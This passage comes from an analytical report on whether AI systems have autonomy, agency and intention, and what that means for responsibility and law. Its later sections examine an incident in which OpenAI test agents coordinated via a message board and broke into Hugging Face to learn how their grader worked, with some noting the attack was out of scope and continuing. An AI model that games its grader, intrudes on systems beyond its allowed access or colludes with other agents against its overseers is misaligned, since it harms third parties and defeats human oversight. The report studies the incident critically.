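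Their other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman's results give this some support, although they did not set out to test it. A system that aims to please would work harder when the user urged it to, and its effort would not depend on which cause a sponsor funded. It is less clear why it would do worse when the prize was harmful, unless it also had an aversion to contributing to harm. Two or three such goals can explain a lot, but each added goal makes it easier to explain any behaviour at all, so the hypothesis needs predictions made in advance.

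Goldstein and Levinstein find agents with tools more impressive than chatbots. A coding agent often writes a list of steps, follows it, and revises it when a test fails. They still hesitate, for three reasons: the user sets the goal, most of what the agent learns disappears after the session, and its behaviour comes from a mix of training and instructions. The first reason does little to rule out intention, since an employee who repairs a database because her manager asked still intends to repair it. The second matters less for agents that save notes. The third is the most serious, because an agent's training and its prompt might conflict, and nobody yet knows how firmly the agent would keep to a plan if they did.

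### The sampling argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no amount of stability would be enough. On this view, a model that draws each word from a learned probability distribution doesn't deliberate, weigh alternatives or commit itself to the output. Randomness makes the output less predictable but doesn't make it anyone's choice. The same applies to models that write out their reasoning first, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

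Keshet adds that a commitment must mean something to whoever makes it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but isn't mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she has broken it, and can stand by it or disown it. Keshet holds that a language model has no standpoint from which to do this.

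Sampling can be random, but it is only the last step in producing a word. An engineer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, without changing the computation before it. If the model evaluates or commits to anything, it does so in that computation. Saying that a model "only samples the next word" does not explain how the probabilities came about, just as saying that "the neurons only fire" does not settle whether a person is deciding something.

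Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the related mistake of arguing that, because developers first trained a model to predict the next piece of text, predicting text is all it does. This confuses the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system came to do. It also ignores later training. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of the first stage but not of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Finding out whether a model weighs alternatives requires examining the trained model. The rhyming experiment found two candidates and a choice between them, where Keshet's description would lead one to expect neither.

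This reply does not defeat the whole argument, because Keshet could accept that "rabbit" shaped the line and still deny that it meant anything to the model. Lindsey's experiment is a partial answer, since the model relied in part on its own internal activity when it accepted some words as its own and disowned others. But it could also be tricked into accepting words it hadn't produced. Experiments on sampling cannot settle whether the states mean anything for the system itself, because that depends on which account of representation and normative force one accepts.

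### Apes, anecdotes and transcripts

Much of what people believe about the intentions of AI systems comes from striking transcripts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers with research in the 1970s on whether apes could learn language. The earlier researchers read human abilities into the animals, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. For example, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have signed for the water and the bird separately. Summerfield and colleagues see the same risks in studies that quote a model's apparent reasoning and describe it in words such as "wants" and "intends" but include no comparison conditions.

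The warning applies to some of the material above. In Tagliabue and Dung's rooms, Opus 4 wrote diary entries about needing to pause and absorb what it had read. A character in a story about a thoughtful AI would write the same thing, and we cannot tell from the entries alone whether they came from such a character or from a system that needed to pause. Tagliabue and Dung say that they use psychological terms for brevity and take no position on whether the terms apply literally.

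A single case can establish that something is possible. If one agent deletes a folder against instructions, then instructions do not always prevent deletion, however often it happens and whatever the reason. An anecdote can also suggest an experiment. But it is harder to tell from a transcript why the agent did it, because several explanations will usually fit. Comparisons can help distinguish between them. Lindsey inserted unrelated patterns as well as the matching one, and Zhou and Ackerman kept the prizes hidden from the judges. Neither result depends on assuming that what the model says is true.

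### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence that bare models evaluate options is fairly good, if evaluation means only representing several options and treating them differently according to what they are like or lead to. The rhyming experiment is more persuasive than the forced choices, because the researchers identified the candidates inside the model and changed the outcome by changing them. Agents do whatever evaluation their models do, though the older agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested often evaluated their options without checking what the situation was.

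There is good evidence that language models have preferences about a particular choice in a particular setting. Bare models rank one option above another far more consistently than chance, and Opus 4 acted on its stated interests as an agent even when it lost coins by doing so. There is much less evidence that these preferences stay the same across wordings and tasks. The three-step account of intention doesn't require that stability, since a person can intend to take the train today even if their tastes change by next year. But it does require the preference to determine which action is taken, and few of these experiments tested that directly.

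Commitment has the weakest support. In a bare model, the best example lasts for one line of a poem. Agents with memory and tools make plans and follow them for much longer, but an agent that reconsidered what to do at every step could do the same. None of these experiments ran the test that Bratman's account suggests, which is to offer the agent a slightly better method and then give it a good reason to stop. Passing that test across many tasks and wordings would be much stronger evidence of commitment than any agent's statement of what it intends to do.

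## Which of the three can exist without the others

A small shop sells about 50 boxes of printer paper a week, and its owner wants to stop ordering them by hand. She considers four systems:

- A timer sends the supplier an order for 50 boxes every Monday. If the shop closes for a month, the boxes pile up.
- A controller counts the boxes every Monday and orders enough to bring the total back to 200. If it finds 140, it orders 60.
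- A language model ranks suppliers when she asks it to. She pastes in three quotes, it recommends one, and she places the order herself.
- An AI agent has access to her accounts, the suppliers' websites and a payment card. It compares quotes, settles on a supplier, works out when to order, and pays. When the supplier writes that its warehouse has flooded, the agent cancels the order and buys elsewhere.

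| System | Autonomy | Agency | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Hardly any, because the owner chose every order in advance | No | No |
| Controller | A little, because it sets the size of each order | Depends on the account: yes for Dennett, no if goals must come from survival, learning or commitment | No, because it never compares options |
| Ranking model | None, because it waits for a request and a person places the order | Depends on the account: arguably yes for Dennett, probably no on the others | No, because it commits to nothing |
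| Buying agent | Yes | Depends on the account: yes for Dennett, probably yes for Butlin if its training rewarded success on long tasks, no if goals must come from survival | Depends on whether it would keep to its choice |

In a normal week the timer and the controller place the same order, but only the controller makes up for a disturbance, because the timer does not restore stock to any set level. If somebody steals 30 boxes, the controller orders 30 more, as the description "it wants 200 boxes" predicts.

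The ranking model is harder to classify. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* follows Dennett on simple goals and denies that a pocket calculator has any, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. The same seems true of a model that answers one question and stops. Yet Dung says that complex language models have the goal of predicting text accurately, because ascribing that goal to them is the best way to predict what they do. By that reasoning, the calculator may lack goals only because doing the sum is an easier way to predict its output.

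The buying agent cancelled its order after the flood, but that does not show it was ever committed to the first supplier, since an agent that constantly reconsidered would have cancelled too. The owner would learn more by showing it a quote 1% cheaper just after it chose a supplier.

### A spider and a paralysed person

Living things provide clearer cases. In 1978 Harry Frankfurt used spiders to argue that what makes something an action cannot be intention. A spider walking across a table is doing something, since it directly controls the movements of its legs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A spider that a draught blows across the same table is not. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* sets out the reasoning in steps:

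1. In the lives of spiders, there is a difference between acting and merely being moved.
2. The difference in human lives is the same one.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. Intention therefore cannot explain the difference in spiders, and so it cannot explain it in humans either.

*Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* raises the objection that spiders may have intentions, using the example of *Portia labiata*, which stalks other spiders. But it also cites Buehler (2019), who thinks that spiders very likely lack conceptual intentions, and that many animals without them still control their behaviour flexibly. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) gives a reason to doubt that the difference between action and mere movement is the same in spiders and humans. He argues that some purposive actions happen without any awareness of reasons, while others happen because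 the agent is aware of reasons for them. If so, intention could still be part of what makes many human movements actions. This would block Frankfurt's conclusion about humans but leave the spider as an example of agency without intention.

The answer also depends on what we want a theory of intentional action to explain. According to *Questions about intentional action* (2009), spiders act intentionally if the theory is about movement that the creature guides, but not if it is about what an agent does self-consciously and deliberately. Guidance is not enough under the working definition, which requires the spider to evaluate its options, prefer one and keep to it. Its agency is easier to establish, because a spider that keeps missing its prey will starve, so on the self-maintenance account it has a goal that it can fail by its own standard.

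A woman so completely paralyzed that she cannot even move her eyes decides to compose a letter to her daughter in her head. She thinks of several openings, settles on a childhood holiday, drops sentences that don't fit it, and takes up the letter again the next morning. She has an intention, and she can fail by her own standard, for example by forgetting the ending. But nothing she does takes effect outside her, so she has no autonomy in the working sense, though her self-government may be fully intact.

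Dung discusses the related case of people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. He considers them agents with diminished agency, because they cannot affect the world without someone else's help. Under the working definition, they would still have some autonomy, since a person who spells out a request by blinking starts something that affects whoever reads it.

The standard theory has trouble with mental actions, so one might doubt that composing a letter in one's head is acting. If deciding to open with the holiday is an intentional action, it seems to require an earlier intention to decide exactly that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele's solution is that the writer needs only the intention to settle how to begin. Her intention to finish the letter can exist whether or not forming that intention was an action.

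### Views that tie the properties together

Anyone who accepts the standard conception, on which agency requires intentional action, must either credit the spider with simple intentions or deny that it is an agent. Other writers relate the properties differently, often by using the same words for different things.

Under the definitions in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995), anything autonomous is also an agent, but most agents are not autonomous. In this framework, everything is an object, which has a set of features and a set of things it can do. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

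Agents in this sense can be very simple. A cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves that person's goal, and it becomes an object again when it serves nobody. A robot riveting panels is an agent too. Its goal came from someone else, who may also have got it from someone else, but Luck and d'Inverno argue that this chain has to end with an agent that generates its own goals from motivations. Greed, for instance, can lead to the goal of robbing a bank, though greed itself is not a state of affairs to bring about.

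One proposed example of a machine that could be autonomous is a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars, but it sets itself the goal of recharging when its power is low and of pausing when it is about to overheat. But an engineer would have given the robot these motivations, and "achievement" just means fitting tyres. It is hard to see how that motivation differs from a goal that came from outside.

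Luck and d'Inverno use "agency" and "autonomy" in almost the opposite way to the working definitions. They call something an agent even if its only goal is derived, so all four of the shop's systems are agents, as is the shelf that holds the paper. For them, autonomy requires goals that come from within, which is close to what the working definitions call agency. Their claim that autonomy requires agency is therefore consistent with the controller placing orders without any goals of its own.

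Writers in enactive cognitive science use "autonomy" in yet another sense. For Francisco Varela, a system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another in a circle and together keep the system in existence, as in a living cell. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to be an individual in roughly this sense, so on their account nothing can be an agent without being autonomous.

In *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, Fred Cummins agrees that autonomy and agency are connected but argues that they are different properties. Tornados and flames keep themselves going, so they can count as autonomous, but they do not strive as agents do. He also doubts that Barandiaran and colleagues' other conditions identify agents independently of an observer. When a cat moves her kitten closer to keep it warm, they say that the kitten is not acting, because the movement comes from its mother. But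 if we take the whole family of cats as the system, the movement comes from within, and the family seems to be acting. Cummins grants that a family of cats may be a poor example of an autonomous system. He concludes more broadly that we can identify autonomy while remaining detached, but when we ascribe agency to a system, we take its side and treat some things as good or bad for it.

This dispute does not affect autonomy in the working sense. A tornado sustains itself without selecting anything, while the shop's buying agent selects suppliers, dates and quantities but does nothing to keep itself in existence.

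Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, come closest to merging autonomy with intention. They draw on a theory from neurobiology that models action as the result of a system's beliefs and preferences. One of their three criteria for agency is "intentionality/autonomy", the ability to ground one's actions in one's own mental states. They argue that an action performed on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other person's mental states. They add that as driving becomes more automated, the intentional decision shifts from the driver to the car. They conclude that the two words can be used "somewhat interchangeably" to describe an action.

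But suppose the shop's owner tells an assistant to order 50 boxes from a particular supplier. By this argument the assistant's action is not fully autonomous, yet she orders the boxes intentionally. Conversely, automation in the driving example moves the selection of steering and braking from the driver to the car, but whether the car intends anything depends on how it makes those selections. Wilson and colleagues build a model in which beliefs and preferences are separate parts that an observer can inspect, so they can look for mental states directly instead of inferring them from how independently a system operates.

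### Scoring several dimensions

It is also possible to stop looking for one property that makes something an agent, and to score each system on several. Dung proposes five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, which at its simplest is seeking or maintaining some state in a range of situations;
- autonomy, which is starting one's own behaviour and, at higher levels, relying on what one has learned;
- efficacy, which is affecting the world without someone else's help;
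- planning, which requires having learned that some things are useful for getting others later;
- intentionality, which is acting for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them is enough for this.

Autonomy in the working sense combines the second and third of these, since it requires both starting an action and having an effect. Dung thinks a system with some goal-directedness can score high on any combination of the last four and low on the rest. He bases the goal-directedness requirement on the example of a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. Strictly speaking, the robot moves and affects the world without outside help, but he gives it no score for either because its behaviour has no purpose.

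That is a reasonable decision about what to count towards agency, but it doesn't make the robot any less independent. Suppose the shop had a program that ordered a random quantity of a random product every Monday. If forty crates of lamp oil arrived, nobody would have chosen them, and no goal would explain them. The program would have no agency, but it would have autonomy, though only in a thin sense.

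On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the buying agent probably has more agency than the controller. But the controller and the ranking model may not be comparable, because the controller places its own orders while the ranking model may be better at planning.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or reached only through people. Goal complexity concerns how many subgoals the system has to balance and put in order, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They score four systems:

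| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are judgements about older systems, but they show that the dimensions can vary independently. The Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four but handles a narrower range of tasks than ChatGPT-3.5. AlphaGo has as much autonomy as Claude but can affect only a game of Go.

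Dung's scheme and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's disagree about ChatGPT. Dung says that language models without tools lack autonomy, because they start only when someone prompts them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 because it composes its replies independently, although a person has to start the task and check the result. They also place ChatGPT above AlphaGo in efficacy, because its answers can influence what people think and do. Dung gives game-playing systems a little efficacy and language models without tools none, because a person has to act on whatever the model writes. The schemes differ because they count different things, so an autonomy score means little unless readers know whether it measures how a system's actions are triggered, selected or overseen, or, like Feng and colleagues' five levels, the role of the user.

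Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles are meant for deciding how closely to supervise a system, and they have no dimension for intention. Their goal complexity dimension does not measure whether a goal is the system's own. The Waymo car reaches level 4 on that dimension because it balances safety, speed and comfort, but its passenger chooses the destination.

*Agency in Humans and AI* suggests why properties that can exist separately are so often found together. It lists seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, planning and learning from feedback. One of the seven is autonomy, the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, while a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust has several. The paper calls the capacities a "functional kind" because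 they work together to help a system accomplish tasks. For example, a system that can act is able to compare what happened with what it expected, which gives it more to learn from.

### Is agency only something people attribute?

Most of these views treat agency as something a system has, although Cummins thinks it depends partly on the observer. In *Agents without Agency*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give one another in social life, and that it can vary with the observer and the setting. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not. They also draw on linguistic anthropology. Some languages grammatically mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell", and in Samoan such markings can give researchers clues about whom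 speakers regard as agents. If agency is such a status, it makes no sense to say that AI models have more and more of it.

Timaite and Castelle also worry that a company could shift responsibility for its model's actions away from itself by convincing the public that the model is an agent. They think their view supports a "social licensing" of systems that companies present as agents, so that companies do not decide for themselves whether their systems count as agents.

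People disagree about which systems are agents, but some of them may be wrong. Dung points out that superficial features such as physical appearance strongly affect whether people ascribe mental states to AI systems. If the shop's owner painted a face on her timer and named it, her customers might start to treat it as an agent. But the timer would still order 50 boxes after a theft, while the controller would still make up the difference.

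The worry about blame is also a reason to reject the attribution view. If something were an agent only because people treated it as one, a company could make its model an agent by convincing everybody that it was, and critics could not say that the public had been fooled. Timaite and Castelle could reply that society should grant the status only for good reasons. But those reasons would presumably include facts about the system that most of the other accounts try to describe, such as whether it pursues a goal when circumstances change. The attribution view is more convincing for statuses that depend on recognition, such as being authorised to buy on behalf of the shop.

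### Which separations survive

Autonomy in the working sense can exist without agency or intention, and both can exist without autonomy. The program that ordered lamp oil had no goal, and the controller orders paper without comparing options or committing to one. The paralysed woman has goals and intentions but cannot affect anything outside her. Theories that seem to rule out such cases use "autonomy" to mean having goals that come from within, maintaining oneself, or acting on one's own mental states. Their defenders can all agree that nobody chose the lamp oil and that the woman's letter existed only in her head. Even someone who thinks agency exists only by attribution can check the shop's records to see who or what selected an order.

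Whether agency can exist without intention depends on the theory of agency. A spider is an example of agency without intention on the self-maintenance account, but under the standard conception, agency requires intention.

Intention without agency is harder still to find. Anscombe's example of the shopper suggests that an intention itself gives a system a standard of its own that it can fail to meet. Suppose the buying agent passes every test of commitment but has no goal except the one its owner gave it. If it settles on one supplier and then sends the order to another by mistake, it has still failed to do what it planned. On this view, anything that can really intend is already an agent, at least in a small way.

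Arguably, the buying agent's plan matters only because the owner wants paper. The same is true of a human assistant's plan to order paper for her employer, and we would still call a wrong order her own mistake. But she also wants to do her job well and keep it, and the mistake gets in the way of that. So the buying agent could have intention without agency only if a plan has to serve something that already matters to the planner in order to set a standard for the planner.

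## What each property means for responsibility, law and moral status

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures hacking ability. Each exercise names a software flaw that the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found one another through an improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging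 Face.

Many of these agents had exercises they could not solve as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the exercises that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the flags by another route. But under their instructions any other route counted as a failure, and they expected a grader to read their records and disqualify them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by handing in their flags.

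### Three questions about the break-in

No person told the agents to contact one another or to attack another company. OpenAI calls what they did "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents chose the target, the methods and the division of labour, and their actions affected real servers, so as a group they were highly autonomous in the working sense. How much each agent started is less clear. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. An agent that accepted such an assignment had not chosen the task, though it usually had to work out how to do it. A group of agents can therefore start something that few of its members started individually.

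It is also hard to say whose goals the agents served. OpenAI's goal was to measure hacking ability, and the attack made the measurement worthless. The agents' conduct fits the goal of getting a pass much better. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as looking for information about the grader, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents, with some agents counted more than once. But some agents ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own exercise, because the results might help the rest. One agent noted that it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the "swarm".

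Training probably explains much of this. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some kinds of cheating and had occasionally reinforced cooperation through channels the agents improvised. On Butlin's account, such training could give a system the goal of passing or cooperating, even though nobody at OpenAI wanted the system to pursue that goal in this way. On the account that goals come from the struggle to survive, the agents had no goals of their own, because failing an exercise did not threaten whatever kept them running.

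Much in the records of their reasoning looks like intention. One agent considered leaving behind a script that would reveal how the grading worked, but deleted it after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20% of spoiling the agent's own result. Another agent promised to end its own run for an experiment, tried to put this off for two hours, and apparently went through with it after being urged to keep its word. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the plan after one of them vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person. The agent that had sent out so many assignments lost interest in Hugging Face once the agents it had sent there found no link to their exercises.

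Bratman's account would lead us to look for conduct like this, in which an agent keeps its plans under some pressure and drops them when they stop serving their purpose. But nobody varied the conditions to see what would have made the agents change their plans, and the reasoning a model writes down is not always what produced its action.

The agents got into Hugging Face to learn about the grader, and the harm to the company seems to have been a side effect. In July, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI as saying that the models had no malicious intent, and added that they may not even have considered the work cheating. The August findings support the statement about malice but not the suggestion about cheating. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that concluded it was part of the exercise. One agent refused to take part. Another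 acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

These findings have limits. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data Wijk and colleagues reviewed came from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover the agents' earlier conduct in training or their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. There was far too much text for them to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they did not have time to check its classification of motives in detail.

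### Was it obedience?

An essay in Social Europe argues that the incident shows a lack of agency, which it defines as the capacity to originate one's own goals. Its test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The agents' assignments were absurd, since many of the exercises were impossible. The writer says real agents would have questioned the exercises or tried to break out to be free, but these systems went to extraordinary lengths to complete them. People also carry out absurd orders, but they have to overcome their own judgement or discomfort to do so, and the writer thinks AI systems have nothing to overcome.

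It is wrong to call this obedience, because the agents' instructions allowed only one route and they took others. The writer could reply that the agents were still serving the assigned goal and had only misunderstood what it required. That is a reasonable description of the agents that wanted a pass and were wrong about the grader. It doesn't fit the agents that sacrificed their own exercise to help others with different ones, because no misreading of "solve this exercise" leads to that.

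The essay attributes the sacrifices to training, which had taught the models to coordinate and help each other, and OpenAI's findings support this. But training explains only where the goal came from, and a goal can be one's own even if somebody else instilled it, as in the example of the farmer's daughter. So the essay's case depends on the claim that the agents could not refuse.

One agent refused, and others limited what they would do. The writer dismisses this as statistical variation, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. But each agent had read different messages by the time it decided, and people's refusals depend on circumstances too. OpenAI could check the claim by taking the agent that refused and rerunning it a hundred times from just before its decision. If it nearly always refused, but stopped refusing when told that Hugging Face had agreed to the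 test, its refusal would be a response to the lack of permission. If it refused only five times, the writer would probably be right. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe such a check.

A spider can be an agent without wanting freedom, so the suggestion that real agents would have tried to get free assumes too much. The writer is describing something closer to self-government, and the incident gives little sign of that. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined it, most of them quickly, and their ethical doubts rarely changed what they did.

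### Responsibility gaps

The Social Europe writer has a practical reason for denying that these systems have agency. If they had it, people might hold them responsible instead of their makers. But employees are agents, and their employers are still responsible for much of what they do at work. Holding one party responsible doesn't necessarily make another less responsible, so OpenAI's responsibility doesn't depend on whether its models are agents.

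Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, arguing that the makers of a machine that learns cannot predict what it will do, so it is unfair to blame them. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) make a similar argument about liability in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. When harm comes from a chain of actions that no person specified or anticipated, the developer may lack the state of mind that the law requires, the user may be too far from the decision, and the system cannot bear legal duties.

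These arguments depend on autonomy. The system must select its own actions, but it doesn't need goals or intentions, so a program that ordered goods at random could create the same problem. The harm must also be unforeseeable, which autonomy alone does not guarantee. The owner of a dog that has bitten two people cannot predict whom it will bite next, but can foresee that it may bite someone.

OpenAI was in a similar position. Its technical report states that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes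 this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response, but adds that this is clearer in hindsight. Nobody could have predicted the attack in detail, but a company can still be at fault for ignoring a general danger.

Robert Sparrow's argument about military robots requires more than autonomy in the working sense. Suppose a fully autonomous robot commits a war crime. Sparrow argued that blaming its programmer or commanding officer would be unfair because the choice was the robot's own, and that blaming the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. But the choice excuses the officer only if it is the robot's own in the way that a soldier's choice is the soldier's. That requires at least agency, and probably self-government. A robot that is autonomous only in the working sense does not relieve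 anyone of responsibility in this way, and an officer who deploys one without knowing what it will attack has taken a serious risk.

Intention produces another gap, because some offences require that somebody meant to do what the law forbids. It seems that nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. The agents may have meant to, but the law does not recognise them as persons who can commit a crime. OpenAI could be careless, even reckless, without being guilty of a deliberate intrusion. If the agents did intend it, there was a deliberate intrusion and no one a court could convict of it. Holding OpenAI liable for carelessness would compensate Hugging Face, though some people may feel that it does not address the whole wrong.

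### How people assign causation and blame

Experiments suggest that people still assign some blame to the humans involved when a machine acts by itself. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, 50 participants judged the story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it chooses to hack bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI at 78.4 for blame and the user at 45. They also thought the losses were much less likely to have happened without the AI than without the user. Of their explanations, 26% referred to what someone intended or could foresee, 20% to autonomy, and 18% to the breaking of a norm.

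The next experiment compared the three versions of the story described earlier. The table gives the average ratings.

| What the AI chose | Causation: AI and user | Blame: AI and user | Could foresee the harm: AI and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2 and 82.0 | 47.4 and 86.7 | 51.9 and 81.0 |
| The hacking | 79.5 and 50.9 | 73.7 and 49.7 | 68.9 and 42.3 |
| The goal and the hacking | 78.1 and 48.0 | 73.2 and 49.4 | 69.3 and 41.3 |

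The user's blame falls by 37 points once the AI chooses the hacking. It would be a mistake to put all of this down to the AI's autonomy, because the user's conduct changed as well. In the first version the user ordered a crime, and in the second they asked for money. The rise in the AI's blame is better evidence of an effect of autonomy, since the AI carries out the same hacking in every version. (The paper gives 159 participants, but its three groups add up to 162.)

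Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. In one version the AI specified the hacking, and in the other the human chose it. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when comparing a human and an AI that had done the same thing. So people treat an AI's choice as important, but less so than the same choice by a person.

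When another experiment added the developer to the story, participants rated it as a major cause, although it was furthest from the harm. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. People who think this way would see no responsibility gap in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI was both developer and user. When the researchers split the AI into a language model and the part that acts, participants gave the acting part the larger causal role. The experiments used short invented stories, and they show how people assign responsibility but not whether people assign it correctly. The findings matter to the law partly because judges and jurors often rely on common sense about causes.

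### How the law finds intent

Courts in common-law countries often leave "intent" undefined and trust jurors to share an everyday understanding of it, according to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025). The paper quotes the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require a plan, so it is easier to meet than the three-step account. Duff also proposed asking whether the person would have failed if the result had not come about. The agents at Hugging Face would have failed if they had learned nothing about the grader, but not if the company had been unharmed. By this test, they intended to get the information but not to cause the harm. Ward and colleagues' formal definition,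 which covers only this direct kind of intent, would probably give the same result.

Nobody can observe a defendant's intention, so courts infer it from what the person did and said. In other cases the law imputes intent, which means it treats someone as having intended something regardless of what they were thinking. Gervais and Nay collect examples of both in *The Phantom Agent*. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he was joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to take it seriously. American statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review. The law treats the owner's decision to use the program for such business as the intent. Companies can be guilty of crimes even though they have no minds, because courts attribute to them what their employees know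 and do.

Gervais and Nay conclude that intent in law has always been more than a description of someone's inner state. In their view, the law uses it for purposes such as deciding which promises bind, how much blame a person deserves, and who should bear a risk. A court can therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the company that deployed the system without settling whether the system has a mind.

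This is convincing for contracts, where the point is to protect people who rely on what others say, but less convincing for crime. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952) to show that courts infer criminal intent from circumstances. But inferring a state of mind from evidence presupposes that the state matters. Morissette had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he honestly thought the casings were abandoned, so his actual belief was relevant to his guilt.

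Some legal scholars have asked whether an AI system could have a guilty mind of its own. Ashton describes a proposal by Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch that a system could be said to disregard the law if it has goals, gathers information, forms strategies, and breaks the law while aware of what the law requires. The agents that stated that Hugging Face was out of scope and carried on come close to this description, at least judging by what they wrote. Abbott and Sarch take Bratman's theory as a starting point for the definition of intent that courts would need.

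Gervais and Nay separate three issues: whether an AI system has legal status, to whom the law should attribute its conduct, and how to govern it. They would not give the system legal personhood, and they attribute its conduct to the people or companies behind it. They propose that courts weigh several factors, instead of applying a single test, to decide when to treat that conduct as intentional for a given purpose. Their experiments examined whether an agent keeps to its objective through a series of failures and whether it comes up with negotiating strategies that nobody programmed, two features they consider legally relevant.

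Persistence is a sign of goal-directedness and may also be a sign of commitment, but nobody would infer that a program intends anything because it retries a failed payment every ten minutes. New strategies show autonomy, because the system selected its conduct and its owner did not. Neither persistence nor new strategies show whether an outcome was the system's aim or a side effect. An agent that keeps negotiating and invents a new tactic may mislead the other party on purpose or as a by-product of bargaining hard, and a claim of fraud could depend on which it was.

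Much of the law avoids the problem because it does not require intent. A company can be negligent without meaning any harm, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside product liability. Gervais and Nay point out that courts have begun to analyse AI systems in terms of product design and foreseeable use, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death case against a chatbot company. Under this approach, a court can ask whether the company should have designed the chatbot differently, regardless of what the chatbot was aiming at.

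### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari propose the Functional Intentionality Test to score how far a system behaves like something with intentions. An evaluator gives the system planning problems and multi-step tasks, interrupts it or changes the conditions, and scores its behaviour from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. The last column of the table compares each dimension with the questions in this report.

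| Dimension | What earns a high score | What it leaves open |
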